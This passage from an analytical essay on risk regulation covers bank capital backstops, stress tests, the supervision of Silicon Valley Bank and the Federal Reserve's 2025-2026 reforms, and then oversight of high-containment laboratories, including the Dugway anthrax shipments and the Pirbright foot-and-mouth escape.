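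Both backstops apply to a whole bank, but their effect is easiest to see in a bank that makes only loans like the one in the example. The risk-based minimum for Tier 1 capital is 6 per cent of weighted assets, so the 3 per cent leverage ratio becomes the stricter rule once the average risk weight falls below 50 per cent. In the Basel Committee's table, that happens at a default probability of just over 0.25 per cent. The output floor takes effect at a higher default probability. If the standard weight is 100 per cent, the bank needs at least 5.8 million of capital for every 100 million it lends. Cutting the estimated default probability from 1 to 0.5 per cent then lowers the requirement by 1.59 million instead of 1.82 million, and cutting the estimate further does not lower it any more.

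A bank well above the floor can still gain by understating its risk. Reporting 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent saves 1.8 million, and neither backstop prevents this. The backstops limit the damage a bad estimate can do without improving the estimate.

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, wanted regulators to go further and rely much more on simple measures such as the leverage ratio. He made this argument in "The dog and the frisbee", a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, without calculating the physics of its flight. Bank models contain thousands of estimated quantities, too many to estimate reliably from a few decades of data, especially because the crises that matter most are rare. A complicated model may fit past data very well and still predict badly. Complexity also gives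 banks more places to hide risk and makes it harder for supervisors to find.

Haldane and Madouros supported this with figures for about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio helped to distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. This is evidence against relying on risk weights, though it comes from a single crisis. It is only weak evidence about the banks' own credit models, because Basel II, which let banks use those models to set capital, had barely begun.

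The main objection to a simple limit is that it brings back the problem with Basel I. If every loan needs 3 million of capital per 100 million, a bank at the limit can earn more interest by swapping safe loans for risky ones, without needing more capital. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang studied European banks and found that a leverage requirement encouraged some extra risk-taking, but that the benefit of more capital outweighed it. Because these banks also had to meet risk-based requirements, the result supports using a leverage ratio alongside risk weights but doesn't show that a leverage ratio would work well alone.

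The German evidence also supports a combination. Fixed weights distort lending, but their errors are visible and the same for every bank, whereas errors in a bank's own estimates are harder to see and tend to favour the bank. Behn and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be better when enforcement is difficult, but they do not claim to have weighed all the benefits and drawbacks. For example, higher capital requirements may reduce lending, and banks that adopted the model-based approach increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that did not.

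### Europe and the United States in 2026

The European Union began applying the final Basel III rules in January 2025, though it postponed the part on trading risk. Its output floor started at 50 per cent and reaches 72.5 per cent in 2030. Until the end of 2032, however, a bank may use a standard weight of 65 per cent instead of 100 per cent for a company with no external credit rating if the bank itself estimates the probability of default at 0.5 per cent or less. The floor therefore depends partly on the estimate it was meant to guard against. For the loan in the example, the lower weight reduces the eventual floor from 5.8 million to about 3.8 million, which is too low to have any effect.

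The United States is moving away from banks' own credit models. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must satisfy both. In March 2026 the three federal banking regulators proposed a single calculation. It would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets and use standardised methods for credit risk (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Banks could still use models for some trading risks, under tighter restrictions (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026).

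Standardised methods do not necessarily require banks to hold more capital. A 2023 proposal would have raised requirements for the affected banks by 16 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). It failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors. The 2026 proposals would lower core capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8 per cent, according to a Federal Reserve staff memo reported by OBA (2026). Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* puts the reduction at about $42.1 billion, including the effects of planned changes to stress tests and a recent change to the American leverage ratio.

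The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The March proposal gave banks no deadline for complying. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) warned in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without a deadline, banks' risk teams would struggle to get resources for the work.

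## Stress tests, bank examiners and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators apply capital rules to one bank at a time, but banks tend to get into trouble together because they hold similar assets, borrow from one another and sell assets in the same falling markets. Systemic risk is the danger that losses spread until the financial system can no longer lend or make payments. Regulators look for it partly with stress tests, in which they imagine a crisis and calculate which banks would survive. They also send examiners into banks to find weaknesses that the calculations miss. Both methods have failed badly at least once, and the United States has been changing both since 2025.

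### Systemic risk has no agreed measure

Two of the best-known measures of systemic risk use share prices. CoVaR, devised by Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, is the loss that the financial system would exceed only, say, 5 per cent of the time while a particular bank is in distress. Subtracting the same figure for the bank's normal state gives an estimate of how much the bank's distress adds to that loss. SRISK, devised by Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle, is the capital that a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. If a bank had debts of 92 million and shares worth 8 million, and its shares lost 60 per cent in such a fall, its equity would shrink to 3.2 million and its assets to 95.2 million. If it needed equity of 8 per cent of assets, it would be about 4.4 million short.

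Brownlees and Engle reported in 2017 that their SRISK measure ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the most dangerous American firms as early as the start of 2005. All five later failed or needed government help. The result is impressive, but they designed the measure after the crisis. Sylvain Benoit and colleagues compared several measures and found that they singled out different firms. The rankings also largely matched those produced by sorting firms by their debts or by how closely their shares followed the market. Jon Danielsson and colleagues found that estimation error alone kept two leading measures from reliably identifying the riskiest banks.

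Combining measures of systemic risk seems to work better than relying on a single one. Stefano Giglio, Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt built indexes from 19 such measures that helped predict bad outcomes for the economy. These indexes could help a regulator anticipate trouble, but not decide which bank to act against.

### Three stress tests

In a stress test, the regulator writes a scenario, estimates each bank's losses and income under it, and checks how much capital would be left at the worst point. The regulator can do this without having to estimate how likely a crisis is. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

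The Federal Reserve uses stress test results partly to set capital requirements. A bank whose capital falls from 12 to 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets in the test, for example, must normally hold a buffer of 4 percentage points above its minimum, plus an allowance for dividends.

The United States first tried to base capital requirements on a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the country's mortgage lending. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade designing the test and began using it in 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies passed comfortably for 24 quarters in a row, until June 2008. In September the government took them over, and the rescue eventually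 cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. OFHEO had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices changed. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted at four to five times the rate the model predicted. The scenario was also too mild. Its house prices rose slightly for the first ten quarters, when new loans are at increasing risk of default, and then fell by 11 per cent from their peak. In the crisis they fell by 18 per cent.

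Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter and added information such as borrowers' credit scores. The improved model would have shown a capital shortage about a year before the takeover. With the actual fall in house prices as the scenario, it would have shown one at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover. Nobody at OFHEO could have known in advance how prices would move, so the one-year figure is the fairer guide to what better modelling alone could have achieved.

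The companies passed even the improved test for most of the period. OFHEO tested only loans that the companies already held or guaranteed. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. Government auditors had advised against projecting future business because the projections would be speculative and would complicate the model further.

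In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the US government announced a stress test of the 19 largest banks. Regulators told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Investors widely regarded the results as credible, and uncertainty about the banks fell. Frame and colleagues consider it critical to this outcome that banks could get the money from the Treasury if they could not raise it privately.

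The European test of July 2011 had no comparable fund behind it. Eight of the 90 banks failed the test, with a combined shortfall of only €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, finished the adverse scenario with core capital of 10.4 per cent of risk-weighted assets, more than twice the pass mark of 5 per cent. Three months later it needed a rescue, in which Belgium agreed to buy its Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg promised to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

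Dexia had financed long-term assets with short-term loans, and lenders pulled back as they grew more worried about losses on Greek and other government debt. The European authorities had not included a default by a euro-area government in the scenario. They also had not directly tested whether banks could keep borrowing, even though a bank with plenty of capital on paper can still run out of cash.

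The American stress test of 2009 succeeded more because regulators found shortfalls large enough to be believed, and had the money to fill them, than because its scenario was severe. Average unemployment that year turned out slightly higher than regulators had assumed in their adverse scenario. The test is good evidence that a credible rescue plan can calm a panic. But the promise of support also made failures less likely, so the test's accuracy is hard to judge, and it is weak evidence that a stress test can predict which banks will fail.

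### What examiners found at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, as customers deposited far more than deposit insurance would cover. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how the bank put much of this money into long-term securities while interest rates were low.

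When rates rise, these securities lose value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth about 80 per cent of its face value once investors expect 4 per cent. By the end of 2022, SVB had unrecorded losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it was selling securities and raising capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

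The official stress tests would not have helped. SVB had grown so quickly that its first test was not due until 2024. In the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, the Fed assumed a severe recession with short-term interest rates near zero, the opposite of what hurt SVB. If yields fall to 0.5 per cent, the bond in the example rises to about 110 per cent of its face value, so a test of this kind could have made SVB's bonds look like a strength. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its review of the failure, SVB's managers also protected the bank against falling rates and removed protection against rising ones. When the bank's risk measures looked bad, they changed the underlying assumptions.

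Examiners did notice problems, which the Fed communicates to banks as "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. Six of them, from November 2021, concerned its ability to meet withdrawals, including the design of its internal stress tests and its emergency funding plan. Examiners also saw weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they issued no formal finding on this until November 2022, less than four months before the bank failed.

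The Federal Reserve's review shows how slowly supervisors acted on their findings. SVB came under closer supervision only when its assets passed $100 billion, because in 2018 the Fed had raised the threshold from $50 billion. A new team took over in 2021 and soon considered rating the bank's governance deficient. It decided it lacked the evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Supervisors did not downgrade the rating until August 2022. Officials then began drafting an enforcement agreement but delayed it while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add anything. The agreement was still a draft when SVB failed.

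Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure in these years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. The reviewers thought this pressure had contributed to the delays, but admitted that its effect on SVB was hard to judge. They were not neutral on the question, because Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review and the pressure dated from his predecessor's time.

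A witness statement published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues the opposite, that examiners were assertive enough but "occupied with processes rather than material risks". The list of open findings partly supports this. At least 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only seven dealt directly with withdrawals or interest rates. But some of the findings about process concerned processes that mattered, such as planning for emergency funding. With a sound plan, the bank might not have had to improvise one in March 2023.

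The Fed's checks on its own examiners also failed to reveal the problem. Each year from 2018 to 2022, staff in Washington rated supervision by the San Francisco Fed, which oversaw SVB, as "strong" or "effective". In 2022 they praised the SVB team's "superior ability".

### Criticism only where harm is probable

The Fed has since adopted a view close to the House witness's. In November 2025 it published new operating principles that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation". Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen examiners' focus, not narrow it (Federal Reserve, 2025).

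*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) added a probability standard in April 2026. For safety and soundness concerns, examiners may issue a finding only if a deficiency has caused significant harm to the bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left alone. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, where "abnormal" means substantially higher than significant. Examiners can still make nonbinding observations about lesser problems, and the vice chair can grant exceptions.

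The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, welcomes the change as fairer to banks and expects that closing resolved findings promptly will prevent the kind of backlog that built up at SVB. Barr warned that the changes would make it harder for examiners "to act before it is too late" (Rugaber and Sweet (2025), in *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision*). He also criticised Bowman's plan to cut the Fed's regulatory staff by about 30 per cent. In June 2026 he said that weaker capital rules and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high" and excessive risk-taking (Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Barr*).

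Examiners cannot directly measure the probability that a bank will fail. Suppose that a weakness raises a bank's chance of failing within a year from 0.5 to 2 per cent. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk as high as 2 per cent would take about 150 years of combined experience from similar banks without a failure, and few banks resembled SVB. Guynn and Williams also give no figure for "significant", so it is unclear whether 2 per cent qualifies. If all 32 banks in the 2026 stress test carried that risk, about two would fail every three years.

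Guynn and Williams ease the problem by requiring only enough evidence to make an estimate "plausible", well short of proof. They also say that a loss would clearly count as significant harm if it left a bank less than well capitalised, even if only at market values, or drained a large amount of cash in a short time. SVB had probably suffered both kinds of loss by late 2022. Its bond losses had nearly wiped out its equity at market values, and clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year. An examiner applying the new standard at that point could have justified a finding about interest-rate risk, and Bowman's emphasis on financial risks might have produced one sooner.

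Under the new principles, examiners would have found it harder to justify their liquidity findings of November 2021. They would have had to argue that a flawed emergency plan created a significant probability of serious harm when interest rates were still near zero and deposits had been pouring in. Yet that was when SVB had the most time to fix the plan. The downgrade of August 2022 might also have been harder to justify. Examiners lowered SVB's liquidity rating from "strong" to "satisfactory" and its management rating to "less than satisfactory". They also lowered the bank's overall rating to "less than satisfactory", even though management was the only one of the six components below satisfactory. The new principles do not allow management to count for more than the other components, but examiners may weigh each component by its importance to the bank.

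The Fed has also changed examiners' incentives by encouraging banks to report any who depart from the principles. An examiner who raises a doubtful concern may face a complaint within weeks, while a missed risk may stay hidden for years. But a bank that finds a deficiency itself and promptly starts fixing it will usually receive only a nonbinding observation. This is a sensible response to the problem in Coglianese and Lazer's model, where firms avoid looking for hazards they would have to fix.

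A more workable standard would probably separate severity from likelihood. An examiner can't say how likely interest rates are to rise by three percentage points, but can calculate what would happen to the bank if they did. If the bank would fail under conditions that have occurred before, that seems reason enough to require a remedy. Regulators would still have to judge which conditions to consider, and the Fed's choice to test for falling rates shows how easily that judgement can go wrong.

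### Giving banks the test in advance

The Fed is also making its stress tests more predictable. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models and invite comments on them and on each year's scenarios. The banking industry had sued for more openness. Bowman acknowledged that the threat of litigation had prompted the reforms, but also defended them on grounds of due process and reliability, according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Banks can reasonably object when a model they can't see determines how much capital they need, and outsiders may find errors in the models once they are published.

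Publishing the models risks encouraging banks to tailor their lending to the test. If a model treats two kinds of loan as equally risky, a bank can switch to the kind that is actually riskier and earn more interest without needing extra capital. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, the Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters compared this to letting banks choose the questions and handing them the "answer key".

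In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr added that banks would focus less on their own risk management, and that the models could "ossify" because the Fed would have to seek comment before changing them. He also pointed out that the Fed can't take back a published model.

The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is the obvious precedent for publishing a regulator's model. The law required their regulator, OFHEO, to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, so the agency published every equation. Frame and colleagues argue that this made the model cumbersome to update and turned the test into a "compliance exercise". Publication would also have let the companies take risks that the model missed, though the study does not show that they deliberately did so. OFHEO's staff also had reasons unrelated to disclosure to leave the test alone, because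 the companies were politically powerful and the agency depended on Congress for its annual budget. The Fed is less exposed to that kind of pressure, and can update its models if it is willing to go through public comment each time.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' stress-test buffers until 2027 so that it could first revise the models in light of comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objecting that this left the buffers at "outdated levels". In the June test, the banks' total capital fell less than in any test since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020 (Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). The smaller fall could mean that the banks were safer or that the test was easier. Barr had warned that changes to the models made the test milder, according to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress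 Tests*.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed approved the final rules by six votes to one (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr voted against them, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed will seek comments every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging will also delay the buffer's full response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 3 to 5 percentage points, its buffer will at first reflect a loss of only 4.

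Regulators can limit gaming by testing a balance sheet dated before the scenario was published. Federal Reserve staff (2025) proposed moving the balance sheet date from 31 December to 30 September to make room for public comment. If the Fed publishes its scenario in October, a bank can no longer change the holdings to be tested that year. But this does little to stop banks from studying the models and exploiting them from one year to the next.

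Barr would rather stop using stress tests to set capital buffers. In September 2025 he suggested setting standard buffers by regulation, with extra capital for particular banks where warranted, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly wants the Fed to use stress tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less from tailoring themselves to the test, and the Fed could try a wider range of scenarios, including rising interest rates. But standard buffers would reflect differences between banks less closely, and supervisors would have to justify any extra capital case by case, when SVB's examiners struggled to justify much smaller demands.

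## High-containment laboratories and their accidents

Inspectors cannot calculate whether a dangerous virus will escape from a laboratory next year the way bank examiners can calculate what a sharp rise in interest rates would do to a bank. They check rooms, equipment, staff and paperwork instead, and regulators have learned much of what they know about the weaknesses in their rules from accidents that happened to do little harm. In the most instructive of these, a US Army laboratory relied for more than a decade on a test that could not show what its staff thought it showed.

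### Biosafety levels 3 and 4

American laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels. Levels 1 and 2 are for organisms that pose a minimal to moderate hazard. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), uses "high-containment" only for levels 3 and 4. Level 3 is for pathogens that can spread through the air or cause serious and possibly fatal infections, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 4 is for exotic pathogens, such as Ebola virus, that carry a high risk of life-threatening disease and may have no treatment.

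Each biosafety level combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. At level 3, for example, air flows from the corridor into the laboratory so that it does not carry germs out, and staff handle cultures inside ventilated cabinets. At level 4, they also wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves fixed to a sealed cabinet.

These specifications come from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The manual is guidance, though funders and regulators often expect laboratories to follow it. The specifications are process-based, but laboratories choose among them through a local risk assessment, which is management-based. They have to consider the organism, the planned work and the skill of their staff. Growing a virus in large quantities may require more protection than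 testing a blood sample for it.

### Binding rules for listed pathogens

The strictest federal rules apply to "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. CDC and the Department of Agriculture enforce these rules through the Federal Select Agent Program. An organisation must register before it can hold a listed agent, and must tell the programme which agents it will keep, who will have access, what work they will do, and in which rooms. Inspectors visit before approving the registration, which normally lasts three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone who wants access for anything that would legally bar them, such as a serious criminal conviction.

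According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 organisations were registered at the end of 2024, of which 181 could work at level 3 and eight at level 4. The programme carried out 196 inspections that year. It had approved 8,902 people for access, and it turned away 18 during the year.

Most of these requirements are process-based. The main management-based requirement is that each organisation must write and carry out a biosafety plan "commensurate with the risk" of the agent and its intended use (CDC, *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations*, 2023). As with food safety plans, an inspector can confirm that the plan exists much more easily than judge whether it is adequate.

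The select agent rules apply to laboratories that handle listed agents, whatever their biosafety level. A laboratory can work with the tuberculosis bacterium at level 3 without registering, because the bacterium is not on the list. GAO found that laboratories without select agents faced limited federal oversight. Those that receive NIH money and use genetically modified organisms must have a local biosafety committee oversee that work.

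### Anthrax and smallpox in 2014

In June 2014, staff at a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical that was supposed to kill them. They put some of the treated material on a plate, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent material to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. About a week later, somebody noticed bacteria growing on the plate, which was still in the incubator. The laboratory might never have learned of the mistake if it had thrown the plate away on time. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, but none fell ill.

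The following month, CDC stopped shipping its most hazardous biological materials. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that by then CDC had also learned that one of its laboratories had sent out a sample contaminated with bird flu.

In July 2014, staff moving laboratories on the NIH campus in Maryland found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. The disease had been eradicated by 1980, and an international agreement allowed only two laboratories, one at CDC and one in Russia, to keep the virus. Some of the vials still contained live virus, but nobody was infected.

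Registration could not have prevented this, because it depends on an organisation knowing what it has. Since 2003, CDC has counted at least 100 discoveries of select agents in places not registered to hold them, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). Some samples had belonged to researchers who had since left, and others had obsolete names on their labels. Inspectors who check freezers against their inventories will also miss samples in freezers that nobody has declared.

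### Dugway's death certificates

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, supplied dead anthrax spores to laboratories that were developing defences against biological weapons. Its staff irradiated live spores, then placed part of each lot in conditions where any surviving spores should grow. If nothing grew, they issued a "death certificate". The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) counts 86 lots that Dugway certified between 2004 and 2015. Because the spores were certified dead, the laboratories that received them did not have to register.

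In May 2015 a company in Maryland found live spores in a shipment. It had tested the shipment only because no certificate came with it, BuzzFeed reported. Dugway still had 33 of the 86 lots, and a new CDC test found live spores in 17 of them. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The concentrations were low, and the Army concluded that the public had not been at risk.

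Dugway cultured only 5 per cent of each sample, the smallest share of any Defense Department laboratory, according to The Washington Times (2015). If a lot contains *k* live spores, spread at random, and the test detects any in the part cultured, the chance of missing them all is 0.95^*k*. A lot with ten live spores would pass about 60 per cent of the time, and the chance of passing would fall below 5 per cent only at about 59 spores. A lot could therefore pass with dozens of live spores, although the regulations required a laboratory with even one to register.

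Testing a larger share would have helped, but a test of half the lot would still miss a single live spore half the time. As the U.S. Army investigators pointed out, only testing the whole lot could guarantee that it contained no live spores, but that would use up all the material meant for shipment.

The calculation also assumes that every live spore grows during the test, which nobody had validated. Dugway tested soon after irradiation, and the investigators thought damaged spores might repair themselves later, though this had not been studied properly. If only half the survivors grew in time, a clean result would be compatible with nearly 120 live spores.

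Two official inquiries disagreed about whether staff had followed procedures. A Pentagon review in July 2015 found that they appeared to have followed their own protocols, but that the protocols were deficient (Inside Defense published the review's main findings). The Army's investigators reported in December that staff had not always followed procedures, and that some had manipulated or carelessly prepared records used to certify the spores as dead. Managers had repeatedly failed to investigate earlier mishaps, including some with shipments, and had played them down in reports to their superiors.

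Even so, the Army could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments. The arithmetic supports this, since even a perfectly performed test could have missed the spores. But the earlier mishaps were precursor events, and investigating them seriously might have led someone to question the test sooner.

Outside inspections did not reveal the problem either. Inspectors came every two to three years, read the written procedures and checked the building's structure and cleanliness, but did not review how Dugway produced its spores. Laboratories also prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to cut back their work with select agents while inspectors were there. Inspectors therefore saw little of the routine work in which the errors occurred.

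### No standard for killing a pathogen

GAO then examined how often laboratories had tried and failed to kill, or "inactivate", pathogens. The Select Agent Program knew of ten incidents from 2003 to 2015, and GAO found 11 more. The programme did not ask laboratories to identify such failures on its reporting form, so officials could not easily count them or look for common causes. In 2004, two researchers in China were exposed to SARS virus that had not been fully inactivated and passed the disease to others, one of whom died.

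Laboratories had little federal guidance on how to show that an inactivation method worked. They interpreted "validated" differently, and some checked their methods more rigorously than others. GAO also found that the programme had referred failures at various laboratories for further investigation, but not two 2014 failures at the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department. GAO described oversight as "fragmented and self-policing".

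A later GAO review found problems with the inspections, according to The Express Tribune. Inspectors had excessive workloads and sometimes worked outside their expertise. A physical security expert, for instance, had to inspect ventilation systems. GAO recommended concentrating on the riskiest activities.

Since 2017 the select-agent regulations have required laboratories to validate their inactivation methods and confirm the results with a test for surviving organisms. That should reduce differences in rigour, but testing a sample still can't prove that the rest contains no live spores. The Army had suggested exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. A laboratory could demonstrate compliance with such a limit to a stated confidence level, which it cannot do for a limit of zero. But somebody could grow a dangerous quantity of anthrax from a few live spores, so a limit that protects laboratory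 workers might not protect against theft or misuse.

### Pirbright's shared drains

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and sheep, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. A publicly funded research institute shared a site there with Merial, a company that grew the virus in large volumes to make vaccines. Merial treated its waste water, but live virus could survive this treatment and flow through the site's drains to a final treatment plant run by the institute.

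Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues attribute the outbreak to contaminated waste water that escaped from old, damaged pipes (*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, 2023). The organisations involved had discussed repairs for several years without agreeing on how to pay for them. The government department that licensed work with the virus also funded research at the site, so it was not a fully independent regulator.

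Either laboratory could have had excellent cabinets, airlocks and training without preventing this escape. A rule that requires each organisation to plan for its own risks can also fail to cover equipment that two organisations share, unless it assigns responsibility for that equipment.

### What the accident counts cover

Blacksell and colleagues searched for published reports of laboratory accidents worldwide. They found 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of pathogens. In 12 of the escapes, the pathogen got past the laboratory's outer barrier.

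Most of the infections are weak evidence about high-containment work. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounted for 154 of them, including 109 in a single American outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. About 81 per cent involved pathogens in the second-lowest of four risk groups, which rank organisms rather than laboratories. Only 42 infections clearly involved pathogens in the two most dangerous groups.

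The United States accounted for 238 of the 309 infections, which seems much more likely to reflect better documentation of American accidents than the country's true share of the world's laboratory infections. More than half of the cases came from just nine online reports. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their figures may be only the "tip of the iceberg". Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

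A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), found 712 human cases between 2000 and 2024. It covers only about three more years than the earlier review, so much of the difference in counts probably comes from how the researchers searched and what they included.

A single escape can also cause more infections than all the other accidents combined. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria after using expired disinfectant, infecting 10,528 people. That is 34 times the number of laboratory infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review. A count of ordinary accidents is therefore a poor guide to the total harm, let alone to the chance that a particular experiment will start a pandemic.

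Canada collects data more systematically. Laboratories licensed to handle human pathogens must report exposures to a national system, Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, even if nobody falls ill. Blacksell and colleagues say its annual reports often trace incidents to staff not following procedures. Because the government knows how many licences it has issued, it can also calculate the number of incidents per licence, which a search of published reports cannot provide. But the system misses exposures that nobody noticed or admitted, so its totals are probably too low as well.

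### Why more reports can be good news

American laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal, even if the agent never leaves the building. The figures for 2020 come from the Federal Select Agent Program (2022).

| Reports of releases | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
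| From registered organisations | 69 | 83 |
| From unregistered organisations | 89 | 190 |
| Total | 158 | 273 |

Unregistered organisations account for 101 of the 115 additional reports. These organisations include hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained a select agent. The increase is therefore weak evidence about safety in high-containment laboratories.

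The longer trend is even harder to interpret. The programme received 83 reports of theft, loss or release in almost four years from February 2003 (USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents*, 2007), but 282 in 2024 alone. The number of registered organisations fell from 291 in 2015 (Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015*, 2016) to 230 in 2024, so growth in registered laboratories cannot explain the recent part of the rise.

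The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose laboratories have 100 incidents a year and report 20. If better training cuts incidents to 50 and greater trust raises the share reported to 60 per cent, reports will rise to 30 even though incidents have halved. Medicines regulators have the same difficulty with reports of side effects.

Illnesses are harder to overlook than exposures. In 2024 organisations provided medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people after releases, and none fell ill. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk of illness at about 0.3 per cent per person. But the exposures varied greatly, some people received preventive drugs, and 876 of the 945 were from unregistered organisations. The bound also applies to the average exposure, while the main worry is a rare exposure that starts an outbreak.

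The Federal Select Agent Program says that, since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness in the public. Blacksell and colleagues list two fatal plague infections in American laboratories. At least one of them, the death of a Chicago researcher in 2009, involved a weakened strain that was exempt from the select-agent rules, so that death does not contradict the programme's claim. A safety record can therefore depend heavily on what the regulator counts.

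### Little evidence about individual precautions

Some precautions have a clear basis. An early study of 50 laboratory typhoid infections identified the cause in 23 cases. In 16 of these, the person had sucked liquid into a pipette by mouth, so the obvious remedy was to stop pipetting that way.

Modern data on laboratory infections rarely point to a clear remedy. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69 per cent of infections to "procedural errors", but their definition includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment, bad technique and suspected breaches of procedure. A laboratory could respond with more training, better equipment or a simpler procedure, but it can't tell from the category which to choose.

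To find out whether a precaution works, researchers would need to compare accident rates in similar laboratories with and without it. To calculate those rates, they would need to know how many accidents occurred and either how many hours people worked or how often they performed a risky task. In a 2008 review, Kimman, Smit and Klein found that many biosafety practices rested on experience and expert judgement. Nobody knew how much particular measures contributed to overall safety.

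Engineers can measure whether a biosafety cabinet contains an aerosol, and it is reasonable to expect less exposure if it does. But such tests can't show how often staff will use the cabinet incorrectly, or whether money for a second safety feature would be better spent on maintenance.

### Changes proposed in 2026

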